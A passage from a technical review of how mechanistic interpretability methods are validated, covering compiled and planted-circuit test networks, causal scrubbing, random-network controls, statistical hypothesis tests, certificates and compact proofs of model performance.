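Each dimension of this network has a known meaning, which also makes the network unrealistic. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping directions. An interpretability tool could do well on compiled networks just by reading the dimensions one at a time. RASP also can't describe a component that only makes a token more or less probable, as the heads in the IOI circuit do.

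Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained a projection into fewer dimensions to preserve both the final output and the output of every layer. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's. It stored each token's destination as a single number, while the compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible destination. The source code therefore no longer described the network exactly.

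### Training a network to follow a program

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) kept the program but trained new weights to carry it out. It built on interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. This method reverses the alignment search described in the previous section. The researcher first fixes the map, for example by assigning a variable to one particular head, and then trains the network to fit it.

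Each training step replaces the value of one variable in the compiled program with the value it has on a source input. In the new network, the step replaces the activation of the component assigned to that variable with its activation on the same source input. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the program's.

This procedure never tests the components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in component A, but component B also adds x and component C subtracts it. Swapping A always gives the predicted result because B and C cancel out. Swapping B alone changes the output, although B should have no part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed a strict version that minimises three losses:

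- The interchange loss compares the network's answer with the program's after the same variable has been swapped in both.
- The strictness loss penalises any departure from the correct answer when the experimenter swaps a component outside the circuit.
- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained this way. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs for tasks such as removing consecutive duplicates or flagging spam by its keywords. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from a collection called TracrBench. The last network follows a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate-token step, an S-inhibition step and a name-mover step. The networks have up to four heads per layer, which is more than the programs usually need, so some heads lie outside the circuit.

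#### Checking that the network uses the planted circuit

To check 16 of the program networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time and measured how often the answer changed. In 11 of them, swapping any circuit component changed the answer essentially every time. No component outside a circuit changed the answer more than 9% of the time when swapped. In networks trained without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuit had large effects.

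Replacing single components with their averages separated the two groups about as well, but zero ablation did not. In one network, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The planted circuits did less well when Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside them at once. The 14 networks that choose between categories kept an accuracy of 63% to 100%. For the network that computes the fraction of "x", none of the answers were within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% were within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. Ablating so many components may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. The outside components could also have learned to compensate for one another, because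 training had swapped only one of them at a time. For the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped about half of the outside components together to discourage this.

The networks look more like ordinary ones than compiled networks do. For the fraction task, the KL divergence between one layer's weight distribution and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network. The networks also responded more like ordinary ones when Gupta and colleagues ablated the parts that the search method ACDC had rejected.

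#### Five discovery methods

With a known circuit, a researcher can score a search method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP and EAP-IG, which use gradients, and with two versions of subnetwork probing, which trains an on/off switch for each component or each connection. For each other method, the table gives the estimated chance that ACDC has the higher AUROC on one of the 16 networks, counting ties as half.

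| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the known circuits distinguished the two methods more clearly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. But they tested only 16 networks and could not detect a difference between the two, which does not establish that they are equally good.

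The poor result for EAP may come partly from how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. A method that relies on gradients could fail on these networks and still work on an ordinary one.

### Planting an algorithm in a language model

Each InterpBench network does one small task. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put a known algorithm into a model that already handles ordinary text. They compiled three RASP programs and distilled each one into a copy of GPT-2-large by training the copy to imitate the compiled network. One program counts the letter "x", one adds two whole numbers, and one checks whether each type of bracket in a string is balanced.

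Training rewarded correct answers and penalised changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text. It also rewarded the model for holding the program's variables in its residual stream, so that a linear map could recover the state of the compiled network after each of its layers. To make the model rely on these variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto replaced the rest of the activation at the last of these layers with the corresponding part from another example.

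The models reached accuracies of 99.2% on counting, 95.0% on addition and 99.9% on brackets, and their predictions on unrelated text hardly got worse. Adding noise to the directions that held the program's variables did much more damage than adding noise to random directions. This is good evidence that the models use the injected variables on familiar inputs.

Unfamiliar inputs gave mixed results. The comparison is with copies of GPT-2-large that learned the same tasks without the injected variables.

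| Test | Injected algorithm | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting, only the letter "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The bracket model behaves as if it had learned something close to the program. The counting model can't be following its program in general, because it usually fails on strings made up only of the letter it should count. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the variables do not seem to hold far from the training data, and that a fully injected algorithm should work on all inputs.

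They also propose using such models to test circuit discovery. The injected program would give only part of the correct answer, because the training specifies which variables the residual stream should hold after each layer, but not which heads and neurons should compute them.

### Known circuits and ordinary models in one benchmark

The MIB benchmark, from Mueller and colleagues, includes one network with a planted IOI circuit, built in the style of InterpBench, and four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks for the ordinary models are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

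The right connections are known only in the planted network, where AUROC measures how well a method finds them. For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues use their two faithfulness scores, CPR for performance on the task and CMD for closeness to the model. None of the three scores tests whether a method has identified what a component does.

The next table compares results for the planted network with those for GPT-2 small on IOI. Exact patching measures the effect of each connection separately instead of estimating it from gradients. The replacement activations come from a paired prompt except where marked "mean ablation".

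| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

EAP-IG does well in both columns, but exact patching gives the best result on GPT-2 small and does worse than random on the planted circuit. EAP with mean ablation does the opposite. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly because it is slow, which limited it to a small sample, and because it treats each connection as independent. The disagreement could also mean that CMD poorly measures whether a method finds the right connections, or that the planted network is too unlike GPT-2 small. One planted network isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

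*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the latest large comparison on MIB, reports eight new circuit methods from three teams but no scores on the planted network, so it does not help with this question. The strongest entries combined several search methods or discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Their best CMD on GPT-2 small was 0.02, which exact patching had already reached. One entry had a CPR of 2.43, which means that its circuits favored the correct name more than twice as strongly as the full model does, averaged over circuit sizes. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on which score was used.

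#### A known task is not a known algorithm

MIB also tests whether methods can locate a proposed variable inside a model, such as the carry in two-digit addition. Every method Mueller and colleagues tried on the carry did poorly. With the best method, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer after 66% of swaps, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Such scores would count against the methods if the network had a planted carry, but here the scores are ambiguous because Mueller and colleagues don't know what algorithm the models use. They say the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods miss.

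They expect that beating these scores will take real progress. But a higher score might come from the map, as it apparently did with the parasite feature that was mistaken for a carry in Llama-3.1 8B. Two new methods that use non-linear functions while learning the map improved the average score for isolating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about these methods and call for further checks that the variables are really in the model.

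### Networks that people can read

Another approach is to let training choose the algorithm but make the resulting network easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes small models trained on Python code with nearly all of their weights held at zero. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. This sparsity leaves each neuron with few connections for a researcher to trace.

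Gao and colleagues pruned these models to the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One of them closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In an early MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
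2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should treat long nested lists as flat. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Conversely, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

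Predicting a failure that nobody had observed is strong support for the averaging account. But Gao and colleagues inferred this algorithm from the weights after training, as researchers do with ordinary models. They have no program to compare it with, and any other mechanism that averages over the text would make the same mistakes. They also chose the three circuits they interpreted manually because these seemed simple.

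*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by another researcher, reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had themselves called for stricter tests than mean ablation.

Even an interpretable weight can be hard to assign to one role. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret far more of the non-zero weights in sparse models than in ordinary ones, but that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

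Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect this method to produce readable frontier models. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This shows that the two models share some information about quotation marks, though they may process it differently.

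### Whether the results transfer

Researchers build test networks to learn which methods to trust on ordinary ones. Rai and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues raised the concern that results on synthetic networks may not carry over, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats it.

Gupta and colleagues measured a large difference between their planted networks and GPT-2 small. In the planted networks, swapping a component inside the circuit often changes every answer, while swapping one outside it changes almost none. They made the same measurement on the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP layer. Swapping a component inside that circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. A method that picked the components with the largest individual effects would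 therefore do very well on the planted networks but much less well on GPT-2 small.

Lindner and colleagues reply that a method should at least succeed on compiled networks, but that this success doesn't fully validate it. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue, for InterpBench, that a method that can't find the circuits in such small, simple networks won't give faithful results on large language models. On this view, a test network is mainly useful for catching failures.

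Testing a method on a network with a known algorithm can catch failures that would otherwise be hard to see. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of tool that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a toy network built from logical operations, the tool could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, the explanation might show A acting on C directly. The explanation would still predict the right output, so someone who didn't know the algorithm could easily miss the error.

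However, a method that fails on a planted circuit may still work elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues concede that a method might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. EAP may be an example, since it did badly on InterpBench, where gradients are unusually small, but matched the behaviour of ordinary models well in MIB. Before rejecting a method, a researcher would need to check whether the algorithm or the way it was planted caused the failure.

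Larger collections of test networks would help show which results depend on the details of one network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) considers InterpBench too small to train a circuit finder that works across networks, or to test one on unfamiliar cases, so it adds new programs and uses 25 cases for development and 16 for the final test. The final test measures transfer from some planted circuits to others. Measuring transfer to ordinary models would require known circuits in those models, and the paper says there is no established way to obtain them.

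### More than one correct description

A test network may also have correct interpretations other than the planted algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of interpretations of tiny networks that compute XOR, and planting an algorithm doesn't by itself rule out alternatives. If a method finds a valid alternative, scoring it against the original program will count it as an error.

In the compiled network that computes the fraction of "x", for instance, the `is_x` dimension holds the same information as the input dimension for the token "x". The attention head averages `is_x`, but saying that it averages the input dimension would also give the right output for every text. An intervention after the MLP layer can show which dimension the head uses, because changing `is_x` affects the head and changing the input dimension does not. In the compressed version, the two variables share part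 of the same space, so an experimenter can no longer change one without affecting the other.

The strictness loss limits the alternatives in InterpBench by training components outside the circuit not to affect the answer. It does this incompletely, as the tests that ablated all of them together showed. The loss also leaves choices open inside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assigned program steps to whole heads, so training could put a step in the weights that determine where a head attends, the weights that determine what it copies, or both. They therefore count the whole head as correct if a method finds any part of it. Researchers can't use the planted program to check a more detailed claim about the head.

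## Controls and statistical tests when the algorithm is unknown

Planting an algorithm changes the network, so it can't show how an existing model such as GPT-2 small works. To study such a model, researchers need checks that don't require knowing the true algorithm. Each check can expose only some kinds of mistake.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method that the solvers of Casper's challenges later used. The researcher writes down the proposed algorithm and says which component carries out each step. If this hypothesis is right, and two inputs give a step the same value, the component's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows and measures how much worse the network performs.

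Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. The third number and a fourth component, C, supposedly don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the correct answer is yes, a scrubbed run could go as follows:

1. D should have the same value on every input whose answer is yes. The experimenter picks one at random, say (8, 0, 4), and reconstructs D's value on it.
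2. A should treat 8 like any other first number above 3. The experimenter picks an input such as (6, 2, 9), gives A the 6, and takes the other two numbers from a random input.
3. B should treat 0 like any other second number that is not above 3. The experimenter picks an input such as (1, 3, 5), gives B the 3, and again takes the rest from a random input.
4. C runs on a random input.
5. D combines these results, and the experimenter compares the network's answer with the correct one.

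Over many such runs, the network should do as well as before if the hypothesis is right. The usual score is

recovered performance = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L is the average loss, which measures error. L_model is the intact network's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the experimenter shuffles the correct answers.

Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction. In causal scrubbing, the researcher only has to specify which inputs a component should treat alike. Unlike the alignment searches discussed earlier, the method doesn't need a map that translates activations into values, so a map can't perform the computation credited to the network.

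Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis assigned checks to three heads, such as whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. Recovered performance was 88% after adding a claim about how two of the heads get their information, 84% after adding a claim about the third head instead, and 72% after adding both. More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass, so a hypothesis with almost no detail can pass easily.

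When tested with causal scrubbing, a simple account of induction heads in a two-layer language model recovered only 35% of performance on text where continuing repeated sequences is likely to help. Letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with some other additions, raised this to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that such results led the team to abandon interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and suspects that part of the reason few researchers adopted causal scrubbing is that it makes their explanations look bad.

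#### Errors that cancel out

A false hypothesis can still get a perfect score, because the score is an average. Suppose each of the three numbers is above 3 half the time, independently of the others. The network answers yes if the first number is above 3, but otherwise it mistakenly checks the third number instead of the second. It is always right when the first number is above 3 and right half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is 75%.

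A researcher now proposes that the answer depends only on whether the first number is above 3. Scrubbing replaces the network's answer with its answer on another input for which this condition has the same truth value. If the first number is not above 3, the new answer depends on the other input's third number, but it is still right half the time. Accuracy stays at 75%, although the hypothesis leaves out the third number, which decides half of the answers. The swaps change a quarter of all answers, but they correct as many as they make wrong.

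In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose algorithm they knew. It could recognise correct hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but it sometimes accepted a false one because errors on different inputs cancelled out in the average. Comparing the answers input by input would expose the error in their example, but it would also penalise a hypothesis for leaving out random variation that doesn't affect average performance.

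The negative name movers could cause cancellation in a real model. An account of the IOI task that ignored them would allow swaps that remove their harmful effect. The resulting gain in performance could hide the loss from swapping the output of a helpful head that the account also left out. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to make it fail, which should reveal such omissions.

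Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. If every repeated name in the data is repeated in second place, the hypotheses "detects the repeated name" and "detects a repetition in second place" allow the same swaps.

### Checking the intermediate steps

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by the network's final performance. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms that also cover the network's intermediate steps. The axioms use one function to translate activations into the symbols of the proposed algorithm and another to translate symbols back into activations.

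| What the researcher does | For one step alone | For all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Translates the network's internal state and compares it with the algorithm's | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Puts the algorithm's result into the network and checks the final output | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The last column is needed because small errors can add up. Ten steps that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could together be wrong on up to half of them. For each axiom, the researcher counts how often the two sides disagree on test inputs and reports an upper limit for the error rate at 95% confidence.

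Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer trained on the logic problem 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten conditions such as "x₀ or not x₁", using up to five variables. The network decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all the conditions, and it is right 99.76% of the time.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer collects the two parts of each condition. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the whole list of conditions against different assignments, of which there are only 32. The network answers yes if any of these neurons is active. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the middle step. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment in a certain set works. The other describes each neuron with a decision tree, which allows for cases where a working assignment makes a neuron less active.

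| Upper limit on the error rate | Simpler rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Putting the prediction into the network changes its answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A researcher who checked only the output would prefer the simpler rules, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. Many mistakes about single neurons don't affect the output, because one active neuron is enough to make the network output "yes".

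The result also depends on the two translations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but they set every active neuron to 2 when they put predictions back into the network. Without this amplification, the error rates in the last row rose to 13.5% and 24.9%. The network evidently responds to how active a neuron is, which a description that only labels neurons active or inactive leaves out.

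A known account of modular addition matched the network perfectly when internal states with the same effect on the answer were treated as equal, but it failed completely when the values of the middle step were rounded to one decimal place instead. The axioms can refute an account under a particular translation, but they don't determine which translation is right.

### Untrained networks as negative controls

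A researcher can also run the whole analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They deliberately used a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests. Anyone who tests 1,000 unrelated measurements at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 to look significant.

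*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. It cites studies in which widely used methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include probes, circuit discovery, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features. Causal abstraction with non-linear alignment maps also fits untrained models perfectly.

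The paper proposes a simple test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and scores each explanation in the same way. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that randomised copies of the network rarely do as well as the original. With 20 copies, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not take much compute.

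One experiment used probes on BERT, an early Google language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

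The control doesn't always remove the effect. Researchers had found that probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations. In Pythia-160M, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Layers with random weights reduced this to 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. So the trained layers do contribute something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

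Randomising the layers but keeping the word vectors shows whether the information was already in those vectors. Shuffling the correct answers shows whether the method would fit any set of labels. A partly trained copy can show whether a finding depends on the later stages of training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than the control agents, which only read the transcript.

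If a method does equally well on an untrained network, its success is not evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism, though the mechanism may still exist. If the method does better on the trained network, this rules out only the alternative explanation that the control tests. For instance, a comparison with random networks wouldn't show which of the two readings of the XOR circuit is right.

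#### Explanations as estimates

For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also makes a broader proposal, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

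Here q is a question drawn at random from the stated set, and D measures the difference between the two answers. If the questions are about activation swaps and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, L(e) equals 1 − IIA.

Under this proposal, researchers would report how much error remains, how uncertain the estimate is, and which alternatives they have tested. If several explanations have the same lowest error, they would report all of them. New kinds of intervention might distinguish between these explanations, but more data would not. The proposal isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

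### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for three properties that an ideal circuit should have. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data make it implausible:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than each other on a given prompt. The probability has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
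- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt has no relation to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality.** Every connection matters. To judge this, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the added connections. Removing a real connection should have a larger effect more than 90% of the time.

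They applied the tests to two networks that Tracr compiled from programs and to four circuits that people had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

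The compiled networks show that a circuit can pass all three tests. A failure is fairly clear evidence that the circuit lacks the ideal property, but the fault may not be serious. The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference, so it rejects a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt but passes one that is much better on half of the prompts and much worse on the other half.

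A pass is weaker evidence, because it only means the test didn't reject the null hypothesis. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the null hypothesis.

Two tests are more flexible and compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their faithfulness isn't due to chance. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

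Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in its IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so both circuits include many unnecessary connections. Ablating the whole model sometimes did less harm than ablating only the circuit when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. The damage done by removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality by itself.

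### Circuits that vary with data and settings

Shi and colleagues tested fixed circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined whether a search would find the same circuit again. It studied the gradient-based searches EAP and EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, using the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks.

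One study relied mainly on the bootstrap. The researchers drew prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, to make 100 new datasets of the same size, and reran the circuit search on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.561, measured as the number of connections they shared divided by the number found in at least one of them. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The overlap was 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because of the repeats, since each new dataset leaves out more than a third of the original prompts.

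Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect on individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the average. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average, so the approximation also adds noise.

Changing the settings could matter even more. The researchers ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each result with a typical circuit for the task. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI, where the two circuits had nine and six connections and shared only one.

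Circuits this small are a harsh test of stability, and the seven IOI circuits were also poor, giving a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The low overlap shows that these searches were unreliable, but not that the model has several good circuits for the task. Makou and colleagues also found, with their copying task, that different connections can carry out the same computation.

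Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under the bootstrap and under other reasonable settings. If the list of connections changes a lot, a researcher shouldn't present one list as a property of the model. A stable list may still be wrong, since a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

### Certificates from finite experiments

Researchers usually measure a circuit on a batch of prompts and accept a claim if the average clears some threshold. With a limited number of prompts, chance can push the average over the threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual practice accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate circuit and 16% of the time with 2,000.

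They propose certificates instead. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. The experimenter can stop at any point without weakening this guarantee. How many trials it takes depends on the information distance D*:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ_a w_a · KL(P_θ^a, P_θ′^a) ]

θ is the network's real mechanism, and θ′ stands for any mechanism that would make the claim false. P_θ^a gives the probabilities of the possible results when the experimenter performs intervention a, and w_a is the share of trials spent on it. KL is the KL divergence, which here measures how much one trial tells the experimenter, on average, about which mechanism is the real one. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism that would falsify the claim, using the best mix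 of interventions.

If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. He and colleagues prove that a suitable experiment approaches this minimum as α gets smaller.

For example, suppose the claim is that swapping certain heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 95%. The closest rate that would make the claim false is exactly 90%. The KL divergence between the two is about 0.0167, so with α = 0.05 the experimenter needs at least 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the 90% threshold.

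#### When behaviour carries no evidence

If two networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input, the KL divergence between their output distributions is zero. An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs then has D* = 0 for any claim that is true of one network and false of the other, so no amount of this data can show whether the claim is true of the network being studied.

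He and colleagues constructed two networks that respond to the input in exactly the same way at the moment when the output appears. One has four units that influence one another in loops, and the other is a simple chain. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right structure took about 17 trials when recording one unit inside the network, and about four trials when recording all four units.

#### Equally accurate models with different circuits

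He and colleagues applied the theory to circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture and differ only in their random starting point. In each trial, they patched the outputs of some heads at the last position from a prompt that repeats the other name. The trial succeeded if the model then scored that prompt's answer higher than the original prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads with a success rate above a chosen threshold.

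All six models were right at least 98.9% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. The published circuit has far more heads, 26, because here the rest of the model keeps running and the test covers only the last position, where the answer appears.

Models with the same accuracy can divide the computation differently among their heads, so their circuit sizes can differ. The threshold can also exaggerate a small difference. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, a threshold of 95% gives a circuit size of two for the first and at least three for the second. In one of the models, the size at this threshold rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

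#### Testing claims about larger models

The next experiments tested seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on IOI, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, He and colleagues searched for promising sets of heads. They then registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at this threshold", along with a predicted range for the number of interventions each claim would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of these, the number fell within the predicted range.

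A claim of this form needs only one set of heads that works, so He and colleagues average the evidence across all the candidate sets and assert the claim once the average reaches 1/α. If no candidate works, the chance that the average ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Showing that no smaller set works takes more interventions because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Excluding all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower bounds from these two tests matched, which gave an exact circuit size.

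The 5% limit applies to each claim separately, so a few false claims among 220 would not have been surprising. But all the certified sets also cleared their thresholds on new prompts. These results apply to prompts drawn from a particular distribution and allow a stated chance of error, unlike a mathematical proof of a network's performance. The three claims without a certificate may still be true.

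The certificates are strong evidence about which heads carry the answer, but they don't describe an algorithm. A trial succeeds when the model outputs the other prompt's answer, which would happen whether the swapped heads computed that answer or only passed it on from earlier components.

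## Proofs and estimates as tests of an explanation

A certificate based on sampled prompts always leaves some chance of error. If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, a researcher can instead prove how often it is right by running it on all of them. This needs no explanation of the network but is far too slow for most networks. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to skip much of the checking, so some researchers judge an explanation by how much work it saves.

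### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs to test explanations of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check every one and see how much accuracy a proof that requires less computation fails to establish.

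According to Gross and colleagues, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network M of this design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

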